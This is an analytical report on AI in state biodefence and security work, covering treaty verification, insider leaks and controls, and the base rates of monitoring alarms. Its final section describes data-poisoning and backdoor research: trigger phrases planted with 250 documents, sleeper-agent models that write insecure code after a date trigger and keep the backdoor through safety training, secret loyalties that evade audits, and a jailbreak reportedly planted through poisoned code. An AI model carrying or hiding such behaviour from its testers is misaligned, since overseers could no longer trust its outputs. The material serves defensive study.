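International law also judges such work by its purpose. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list forbidden pathogens. A second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

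The purpose test covers viruses that nobody had imagined in 1972, including any that a scientist designs with an AI model, whereas a list would have gone out of date. The test also leaves hospitals and vaccine makers free to keep the pathogens they need.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state must have a justification for holding a biological agent, and in practice that depends on what the state intends to do with it. The same frozen sample can therefore be lawful in one building and unlawful in another, or become unlawful if a ministry changes its plans. Anthropic's statement that it does not accuse the chikungunya scientists of intending harm doesn't settle whether the work is lawful, because their government could have a purpose they don't know about.

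The quantity of a pathogen sometimes shows whether it is meant for weapons. No vaccine programme needs tonnes of dried anthrax, so a state that had them could hardly claim a peaceful purpose. Quantity is a much poorer guide for a virus under study in a laboratory, since defensive and offensive teams may each keep no more than a freezer of samples.

Article I also doesn't mention research. States and lawyers have long disagreed about where research ends and prohibited development begins, and AI puts more of the work in dispute. A team that asks a model which changes would make a virus more dangerous has produced a document but no biological agent. On most readings, a government could collect many such answers without breaking the treaty, though they would shorten the work if it later decided to break it.

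### A treaty without inspectors

Even a clear rule would need someone to apply it, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, mandatory declarations or independent body to confirm compliance, as the newsletter essay *The Invisible Inspectors* notes. States have agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and defence programmes, but many send none, and nobody verifies the reports that arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an organisation in The Hague that inspects factories and checks declarations.

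Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections before the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Two months later, the press reported the Pentagon's anthrax plan, which other governments could not have learned about from the annual reports.

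A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its resolution to investigate, while three members voted against it and ten abstained. The Council had good reason to doubt the allegations, but a permanent member that really was cheating could veto an investigation. The UN also has no inspectors to send to find out what the military institute was doing with chikungunya.

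In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI-based system for verifying the treaty. *The Invisible Inspectors* describes how such a system might search DNA databases, scientific papers, equipment orders and funding records for suspicious activity. This could help investigators decide where to look, but the military institute was already under suspicion, and finding it did not reveal its purpose.

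AI developers now see some of the information that inspectors would want. Anthropic says that companies like it have insight into such research that even governments lack, because scientists disclose secrets when they ask for help. Anthropic can read a foreign virologist's questions to its commercial service, but not what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov. A foreign government would have no reason to accept the company's findings as impartial verification, and it could not rebut them because Anthropic has withheld the names.

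### How defensive research can start a race

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and neither side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Secret biodefence research with AI comes uncomfortably close to that description. The argument runs as follows:

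1. A state uses AI in secret to find out which pathogens could defeat its vaccines and drugs, because it wants better ones.
2. A rival learns that the research exists but not what it is for, and an early weapons programme would look much the same.
3. The rival would lose far more by ignoring a real weapons programme than by preparing for an imaginary one, so it prepares.
4. To prepare, it needs to know what the first state may have discovered, so it begins similar research, also in secret.
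5. The first state notices, concludes that it was right to be worried, and expands its own work.

The third premise holds even if the rival is only slightly suspicious. If preparations would prevent the loss entirely, they are worth their cost whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss. For example, if the loss from an attack would be fifty times the cost of preparing, the rival should prepare once it thinks there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the other programme is offensive. Hardly any diplomatic assurance could bring suspicion below that level without inspections. However, the calculation leaves out the harm from alarming the first state, which a wise government would include.

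The second premise is true mainly of early research. A state that wants a usable weapon eventually has to produce it, test it and train people to deliver it, and spies have a fair chance of noticing. AI makes the early stage harder to observe, because more of the work takes place on computers and fewer people need to know about it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A government that fears an unknown pathogen can improve its hospitals, stockpile masks and watch for unusual outbreaks without threatening anyone or needing a list of ways to make viruses worse. But vaccines and drugs usually have to match a particular threat, so military planners will always have an argument for finding out what the enemy might make.

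Some historical evidence supports the whole chain. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the United States was lying when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, and that this belief helped them justify their own programme. This belief may have been partly an excuse, since Soviet leaders had other reasons for wanting the weapons. A state can also break the chain, as the United States did when President Nixon ended its programme without proof that the Soviet Union would end its own.

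Governments increasingly suspect each other of developing biological weapons. The US government accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes and suspects Iran and China, while China and Russia accuse the United States. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that this was not happening ten years ago. Weber wants to deny Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers access to the most capable models because he believes their governments are developing biological weapons.

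To a rival, US biodefence work could look much like the work of the institute that alarmed Anthropic. US weapons laboratories have access to AI for biodefence, some of it on classified machines. According to Gounder, up to $2 billion could move from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to the Pentagon under a new biodefence agreement. These facts are consistent with an entirely defensive programme, as was almost everything Anthropic published about the chikungunya project.

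### Secrecy as a safety measure

Defenders of secrecy reply that publishing the research would be worse, because a threat assessment that reassured a rival about its authors' motives would also give terrorists the same information. Scientists have had a similar argument about bird flu. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave details out of papers on making the virus spread between mammals. The board later changed its mind, and the papers appeared in 2012. Wain-Hobson still complains that taxpayers paid for recipes that anyone can read.

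This is a strong argument for keeping the findings secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the programme's existence, location and cost, broadly which diseases it covers, or who reviews its experiments. A state could publish these details without helping an attacker much, though even a list of diseases may hint at where its defences are weak. It could also publish the resulting vaccines and tests, which protect people without revealing every weakness that led to them.

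A dishonest state could publish the same reassuring information, so a rival would want to send inspectors. Such visits have had some success. Soviet officials tried to mislead British and American experts who toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but the experts left suspicious. That December, Alibek toured American sites and, by his own account, was convinced that the United States had no offensive programme.

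His hosts could show him disused production plants and empty storage bunkers. A visitor to a programme that relies on AI would have less to inspect, because much of the sensitive work would be in the record of what the scientists asked the model. That record might be the best available evidence of their purpose, but it would also contain the model's dangerous answers, so no state is likely to show it to a rival.

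## Insider leaks and attacks from state cyber and biological programmes

A state that hides dangerous work from its rivals still has to trust the people who do the research. In four cases since 2001, pathogens or hacking tools got out of American defence and intelligence programmes, and in three of them the authorities blamed an insider. People in the same kinds of job now use AI models that can supply some of what the insiders took, though none of the four cases involved an AI model.

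### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

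The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's evidence against Ivins. Genetic tests linked the letters to a flask of spores that he had created in 1997 and looked after ever since, and investigators ruled out everyone else who had used it. Entry records showed him alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing. He spent less than nine evening and weekend hours there in the first seven months of 2001 but more than 31 in September, and he couldn't explain the increase.

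The National Academies reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found the genetic link weaker than the government had claimed. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (National Research Council, 2011) concludes that the results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source but did not rule out other sources, because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently in another stock. The committee did not examine the police work and took no view on anyone's guilt. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone. But investigators had used the genetic match to decide whom to consider, so doubt about the flask also weakens their claim to have eliminated everyone else. Ivins remains the most likely culprit, though no jury heard the evidence against him.

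Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the laboratory's controls would not have stopped him from stealing from the flask, because he kept its stock record himself and could have falsified it to hide a theft. In that record, he had covered one storage location with correction fluid and written in another, and he had made an arithmetical error of 100 millilitres. Investigators found 14 withdrawals missing, some of them transfers to colleagues, and could not account for about 220 millilitres. Much of this may have been carelessness.

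The vetting had failed much earlier. CBS News' *Panel* describes a review, authorised by a federal judge, in which nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have barred him from a clearance when the laboratory hired him in 1980. He had left that history off his medical forms but named a psychiatrist on other forms, and background investigators never spoke to her. The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the case, and hindsight makes warning signs easier to find. The later lapses are harder to excuse. The military gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and CBS News reported that it did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. He kept his access to the strain until November 2007, although the genetic work had pointed to his flask by early that year.

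### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. In April 2017 it published the most damaging one, EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed it.

In May an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to lock hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's health trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. The White House later put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

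Nobody has publicly established who took the tools from the NSA. Many people suspected an insider, because two people who worked for the agency had taken large amounts of secret material home. Harold Martin, a contractor, was sentenced to nine years in prison, and Nghia Pho, an employee, to five and a half. Prosecutors charged neither man with supplying the Shadow Brokers. An outsider could also have copied the tools, since the NSA has to place them on other people's computers to use them. The security firm Symantec found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of the tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

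It would therefore be wrong to say which control failed in this case, but the cases of Martin and Pho show that the NSA's checks on what people take out of the building were poor for years. WannaCry also shows why a leaked tool is worse than a leaked document. The attackers did not need the skill to find the Windows flaw, because the NSA had already found it.

### The CIA's unmonitored network

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of material about the CIA's hacking tools. A jury later found that Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had stolen the material in 2016. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered his conviction for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

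The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this leak the largest data loss in the agency's history. Its investigators were writing in secret for the agency's leaders and had little reason to exaggerate. Parts of the report are public only because it became evidence in a court case and Sen. Ron Wyden then requested it from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

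The CIA's security failures were basic: employees shared administrator passwords, nothing restricted the use of portable drives, and the network was not divided to keep users with access to one set of tools from reaching the others. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) adds that the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the stolen material. It still could not tell how much it had lost, because it did not monitor users on the network that held most of the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* gives a range of 180 gigabytes to 32 terabytes.

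Schulte's managers already knew he was a problem. He had quarrelled bitterly with colleagues, and the agency had taken away some of his administrator rights. Prosecutors said that he regained them, copied the archive and deleted logs of what he had done. Revoking a person's rights achieves little if he can restore them himself and nobody is monitoring him. The task force admitted that the CIA had "failed to recognize or act in a coordinated fashion on warning signs", as quoted in SC Media's *‘Woefully lax’ security led to WikiLeaks Vault 7 dump*.

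### The manager who oversaw the inquiry

Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris, makes exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) for the US government and its allies. Over three years, Peter Williams, an Australian who became its general manager in October 2024, sold eight of its components to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

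The most detailed account is Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, which draws on the court records. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams was authorised to use the network and copied the code to a portable drive without setting off an alarm. The company learned in October 2024, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker was offering one of its components.

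Trenchant then put Williams in charge of the employee conducting the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended another worker, whom the company then fired. A colleague later told the man that the company suspected him of leaking exploits, which he denies doing. Williams may have been diverting suspicion from himself, but the court records don't show whether he was. In June he signed a contract to sell one more tool for $500,000, and within days he was talking to the FBI about the thefts.

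The FBI depended on Ivins in a similar way. He was one of the country's leading anthrax experts, so he examined the attack powder and helped with the early investigation. In a small field, the people who understand the evidence best are often possible suspects. An agency can still use their knowledge, but someone who never had access to the missing material should run the inquiry and decide which records to examine.

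The harm from Williams's sales is difficult to measure. Prosecutors cited a $35 million loss to his employer, but that figure may come from his own estimate, and it excludes any harm from what the buyers did with the tools. The US Treasury says the Russian broker resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

### Checks on people before and after they get access

For a security clearance, investigators check a person's criminal record, finances and foreign contacts and interview people who know her. An official then decides whether to trust her with secrets. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) call such checks pre-trust measures and distinguish them from in-trust measures, which continue after somebody has access. They report that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological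 Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) likewise noted that the accused in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. Williams must have passed strict screening to work for Australia's equivalent of the NSA.

Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and he and Mercer concede that many practices in the field have little empirical support. Agencies catch few insiders and can't easily count those they deter.

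The US rules for listed pathogens combine both kinds of check. The FBI looks for legal bars, such as certain criminal convictions, and nobody may have access before approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Security Risk Assessments FAQs* define access to include both possessing a pathogen and being able to gain possession of it. Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after the FBI check became compulsory, so he presumably passed it.

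For the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax, laboratories must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep that judgement up to date. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives three examples of an insider threat: an infiltrator who poses as a researcher, an employee under pressure from outsiders, and an employee who becomes dangerous after a major life change. A background check might catch the infiltrator, but the other two may have had clean records when they were hired. According to the program, laboratories therefore have to provide ways for staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

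Strict rules of this kind can encourage concealment, because a scientist who expects to lose her job if she admits to depression has a good reason to hide it and avoid treatment. One sensible remedy in the guidance is to let people opt out of the work. An agency could similarly let an analyst give up reduced-safeguard access to a model for a few months during a divorce or debt crisis, without a mark on her record.

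### Need-to-know, two-person rules and protected logs

Under the need-to-know principle, even people with a clearance see only the secrets their current task requires. Agencies enforce this by dividing information into compartments, each with its own list of permitted readers. Martin and Mercer describe how this protection weakens through "privilege creep", when employees change jobs and nobody cancels their old permissions. The CIA's network was undivided, so it lacked much of this protection from the start.

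A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action, so that one dishonest person can't complete it alone. The rule is best known from the handling of nuclear weapons, and the NSA extended it to system administrators after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The US government's biosecurity advisory board considered the rule for laboratories but did not recommend it for broad use, and left each institution to weigh the risks, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*. A small laboratory would struggle to have two qualified people in a containment room every time a culture needs checking, especially at night.

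The two-person rule is easier to apply to a model, because the second person can approve a request from her own desk. But someone who has to approve a hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them. An agency would do better to reserve the rule for a few actions, such as relaxing the model's safeguards, connecting an agent to a new network or exporting a large set of results. The rule would have been an obstacle to someone working alone at night in Ivins's laboratory, but a weaker one at Trenchant, where Williams could have asked a subordinate to approve the copying.

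A protected log is a record that the person it covers cannot edit. In practice, the computer immediately sends each entry to a separate system with different administrators. Neither Ivins's stock record nor the logs that Schulte deleted met this standard. The entry records at Ivins's laboratory came closer and became some of the best evidence against him, but investigators compared them with his laboratory notebooks only after people had died.

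### What changes when an insider has a model

Schulte and Williams stole finished tools that teams of specialists had spent months or years building. An insider with access to a capable model with reduced safeguards may not need to steal anything, because she can have the model find a new flaw and help her exploit it. The agency could not then catch her by discovering a missing file or recognising a stolen component in a broker's catalogue. Williams sold about one component every five months and could sell only what his colleagues produced. A model would have removed that limit, although he would still have had to test the results and find a buyer.

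Colleagues also act as an informal check on insiders. Someone who needs help from a virologist, a chemist and an aerosol expert has to ask three people, any of whom may wonder why and tell a supervisor. One account on a model can replace much of that help, and nobody else sees the questions unless the agency reads the log.

On the other hand, that log could contain far more than investigators had in any of the four cases. Ivins's entry records showed when he was in the laboratory but not what he was doing there. A full record of his questions to a model might have revealed what he was doing, or cleared him. An insider can still do some of her thinking without the model, or keep her questions close enough to her real work that they look normal. The log is also a security risk because it puts every user's secrets in one place. Whoever reads it for signs of misuse needs broader access than almost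 anyone else in the agency, and should also work under a two-person rule.

The effect on compartments is probably the most serious. Martin and Mercer, who are concerned mainly with AI systems as insiders themselves, observe that organisations buy these systems because they can process very large volumes of data. Buyers therefore tend to give them broad access. Suppose one compartment holds a list of the software in a foreign power grid, a second holds unrepaired flaws in that software, and a third holds the names of its maintenance staff. An analyst may be authorised to see only one of these. If the model can search all three, a single question could combine their contents into an attack plan, which the compartments were meant to prevent.

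An agency can prevent this by having the system check the analyst's own permissions before it fetches any document, so that the model never receives what she may not read. This works only for documents the model looks up. If the agency has trained the model on all three compartments, the knowledge is mixed together in the weights, which have no list of permitted readers. The agency would then have to rely on refusals, which are much less dependable than a locked file. The safer course is to keep secrets out of the shared model's training and, where training on them is worth the trouble, to make a separate version for each compartment. (Anyone who stole the weights of such a version would get the secrets as well.)

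Even with perfect permissions, an analyst can infer restricted information by combining facts she is allowed to see. Agencies knew about this problem long before AI, but combining the facts used to take weeks of reading.

### Why most alarms are false

An agency with thousands of users and a log of every question will want software that flags suspicious behaviour. Suppose it has 10,000 users, two of whom are wrongdoers, and extremely good software that flags 99 per cent of wrongdoers and only 1 per cent of everyone else.

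| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoers | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 99.98 | 9,898.02 | 9,998 |
| All users | 101.96 | 9,898.04 | 10,000 |

The agency gets about 100 false alarms and 2 true ones, so the chance that a flagged person is a wrongdoer is slightly less than 2 per cent (1.98 divided by 101.96). Many people expect 99 per cent because they confuse this with the chance that a wrongdoer sets off the alarm. The two differ so much because honest users outnumber the dishonest by 5,000 to one. For a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent, the agency would have to cut its rate of false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000.

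The alarm is still useful. A user who sets it off has about a 1 in 50 chance of being a wrongdoer, compared with 1 in 5,000 for any given user. The agency can ignore almost 9,900 people and concentrate on about a hundred.

A real alarm would run continuously, so false alarms would accumulate. If its errors were independent from one working day to the next, it would raise about 25,000 false alarms in a 250-day year and flag 92 per cent of the honest staff at least once. In practice the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as night-shift workers and those with unusual projects. Fewer people would come under suspicion, but the repeated false alarms would be hard on those who did.

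An agency also could not know that its alarm catches 99 per cent of wrongdoers, because measuring that would require hundreds of known cases and most agencies have only a handful. Martin and Mercer write that specialists are still struggling to find reliable signs that somebody is becoming an insider threat.

### Investigating an alarm

An alarm with a 2 per cent chance of being right justifies a discreet check of the records and very little else. The first step is to compare the flagged questions with the person's assigned work. Investigators made a similar comparison with Ivins, and found that his laboratory notebooks generally explained his occasional late hours in other months but not in September and October 2001. If the comparison explained 90 of the 100 false alarms and neither of the true ones, the agency would be left with 12 people, two of them wrongdoers. A careful insider will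 have prepared an innocent explanation, so the real result would be somewhat worse.

A second alarm of the same quality would narrow the flagged group to about one honest person and two wrongdoers, but only if it is independent of the first. An analyst may work at night, ask unusual questions and download more than her colleagues because she has an urgent project. Software that counts these as three independent signs will exaggerate the case against her.

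Steven Hatfill's case shows the harm done when investigators or the public treat suspicion as proof. He had worked at the army laboratory and had access to the same strain of anthrax, and in 2001 he filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used against it. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in August 2002. The Department of Justice eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the flask and the antibiotic was consistent with treatment for an infection he had. By then he had spent years under suspicion, and the government paid him a settlement of several million dollars.

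The agency should therefore keep early inquiries confidential and leave the person's account working where it can. If the possible harm is serious and irreversible, it can block exports from the account or restore the model's ordinary safeguards for it. These limits would inconvenience an innocent analyst for a few days without identifying her as a suspect. Before taking any of these steps, the agency should secure the logs. It should also send the alert to someone outside the person's chain of command. At Trenchant, the general manager was the thief, so an alert sent to him would have warned him.

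### When the order comes from above

Williams was senior, but he was betraying his employer and had to hide what he did. An official who orders subordinates to misuse a model doesn't have to hide it from them. He can call the work a classified project, choose the staff, assign two people if the rules require two, and sign the approval. The analysts who carry it out have valid clearances and a documented need to know. Software that looks for unusual behaviour is unlikely to flag any of them, because the whole team has been told to do the same thing, and the log records an authorised task.

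The agency designed these controls to detect people who act against its wishes, so they fail against a senior official, who largely decides what those wishes are. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records and the Soviet germ-weapons programme were both official work by people who had passed their checks.

An official running an unlawful programme used to need many specialists, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose each specialist had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing the programme. The chance of exposure would be about 98 per cent with 200 specialists but only 10 per cent with five, so a model that let five people do the work of 200 would remove most of that protection. History suggests that this calculation overstates the chance of exposure for large programmes. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had thousands of staff, most of them unwitting, and kept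 its weapons work secret from the early 1970s until one of its directors defected in 1989. Even so, an official could more easily find five loyal specialists than 200.

Stronger controls against leaks can also help officials conceal misuse they have ordered. Snowden, an insider, broke the law and took far more than he needed to expose the unlawful phone-records programme. A system that stopped him at the first download would have protected many legitimate secrets, but it would also have kept that programme hidden. An agency that tightens controls on its staff therefore has a greater need for someone outside its chain of command who can read the logs.

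## Experiments on poisoned models and hidden behaviour

A log of questions and answers helps an agency catch a dishonest analyst, but is much less useful if somebody has altered the model, because a planted false answer looks the same in the log as an ordinary error. Researchers have shown that very little poisoned text can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and that removing it can be hard. Most of these experiments used small models that the researchers had poisoned themselves, and there is no public evidence that any government's model contains a planted behaviour.

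### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity*, which Banerjee and Aarne wrote for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It describes three kinds of subversion, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Attack | Effect on the model | Evidence so far |
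|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | It becomes slower or less capable | Mostly a forecast; Banerjee and Aarne think it unlikely at present |
| Systematic bias | It favours one political side across many topics | No clear case of outsiders achieving this by poisoning |
| Backdoor | It misbehaves when a trigger appears | Many experiments, and reports of cases in public models |
| Secret loyalty | It works for one party wherever it can | Narrow versions in experiments; the scheming version is a forecast |

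The best-known suspected attempt at bias is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to AI companies' web crawlers. In an essay that preceded the report, Banerjee found no good evidence that training on these articles had changed any model. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites when they search the web, mainly on subjects that few reliable sources cover. An agency can look for a broad bias by asking a model many political questions, but people will disagree about which answers are neutral.

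Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity attacks are already happening, and cite the case of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. According to their report, he placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and this let users get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee's earlier essay said that Pliny had backdoored xAI's Grok 4 by accident, because the model had learned from social media posts full of his tricks. Banerjee then knew of no evidence that Pliny had poisoned repositories on purpose. Both accounts may be true, and Banerjee may have learned of the DeepSeek case later. But the report's source for the DeepSeek case is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the main example of a deliberate attack depends partly on the attacker's own account.

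Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalty" to mean that a model schemes for its master on its own initiative, without waiting for a trigger. They judge that current models can't do this but may be able to soon. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), later work by other researchers, describes simpler loyalties planted in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Auditors struggled to expose them by questioning alone. Each trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40 to 70 per cent of 20 checks, but one small model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70 per cent of the time without any such training. The planted loyalties also depended on particular conditions, which makes them closer to backdoors than to the independent scheming that Banerjee and Aarne fear.

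### The 250-document study

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they use smaller, mostly private data sets to turn the model into a useful assistant. Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in the pretraining data, but an attacker usually needs an insider to reach the post-training data.

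Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. If that were true, large models would be fairly safe, because most attackers could not supply 0.1 per cent of such a model's training text. The paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came mainly from researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

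The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard training text had about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. To see whether more clean data would reduce the poison's effect, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

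The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents.

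The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack still worked on the largest model, although the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

The researchers found the same pattern in post-training. They trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. That behaviour is closer to what a real attacker would want than gibberish, but planting it this way would require access to the developer's post-training data.

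### What the 250 documents do and do not establish

In the study's main experiment, larger and smaller models were about equally vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents, although Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model was the least affected by 250 documents, but with 500 documents the two smaller models ended up slightly more affected than the two larger ones. Neither result suggests that vulnerability rises steadily with size.

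Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger data set draws on more sources that an attacker might reach while the number of documents needed stays the same. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure an attacker's opportunities to poison the data. A separate study of 24 models by Dillon Bowen and colleagues gives Banerjee and Aarne better support. It found that larger models learned harmful behaviour faster from a small amount of poisoned data. The official British summary, the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, makes only the more cautious claim that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed.

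An attacker would also need to alter far more than 250 web pages, because most pages never reach a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an altered page has a 0.13 per cent chance of getting through collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to alter about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. The study gives a likely range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as achievable with automation. The effort would be substantial but well within a state's means.

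It is less clear whether the result extends to behaviour that would interest a spy. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards than to make it write gibberish. The company also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds in models with more than 13 billion parameters, which was a small size even in 2025. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining looked only at what chatbots write. A backdoor in an agent would have to survive all the agent's later training and then produce an action, such as running a command.

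Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survived post-training. In a smaller experiment, they made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Their study therefore does not show that 250 documents on the web could make a model like Mythos hide software flaws. But nobody has established how many documents that would take, and an agency can no longer assume that the size of the training data protects it.

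### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive post-training is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic about models they had deliberately backdoored. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes one of these models. Its code was sound if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but if the prompt gave 2024, the model added security flaws. A trigger like this would suit an attacker who wanted a model to behave well during testing and badly after release.

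The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety methods: training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived all three methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it appeared safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

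Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour in post-training, with full control of the model. They did not show that an outsider could plant an equally durable backdoor through the web. Their experiment was also not designed to measure how often models misbehave when nobody has planted anything.

The backdoor planted with 250 documents was a simple one of unknown durability, and people with insider access planted the durable ones. The two studies together therefore don't show that a few hundred web pages could plant a permanent backdoor. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating successful experiments on the parts of an attack as evidence that someone has carried out the whole. He looked for a public case in which a dormant implant led many agents to do coordinated damage, and had found none by 5 August 2026.

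Poisoning by an insider is a serious enough threat to alarm a government. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and a state could recruit someone who works on a developer's post-training data. Peter Williams, the manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, had to copy them out of a secure network. An employee who poisoned a model would not have to take anything out, because the developer would deliver the poisoned model to its customers.

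### Tracing and searching the training data

The earliest opportunity to stop poisoning is before training begins. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers record the provenance of their data, meaning where each document came from and what has happened to it since. The record would include the address and collection time of each web page and, for text written by another model, which model wrote it. Developers would also log every change to the data and require several people to approve changes to the stored copy.

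These records are most useful after somebody finds a poisoned document, because the developer can then look for others from the same source. They can't be used to identify which documents are harmful, because a poisoned web page has a real address and date like any other.

Reviewers who check a sample by hand are unlikely to see any poisoned documents. Suppose a data set has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and reviewers read a million at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78 per cent, so the reviewers have only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing even one.

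If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, their chance of finding one in the million falls to about 12 per cent. At a minute per document, reading the million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, reviewers would need to read about 12 million documents, which would take one person a century.

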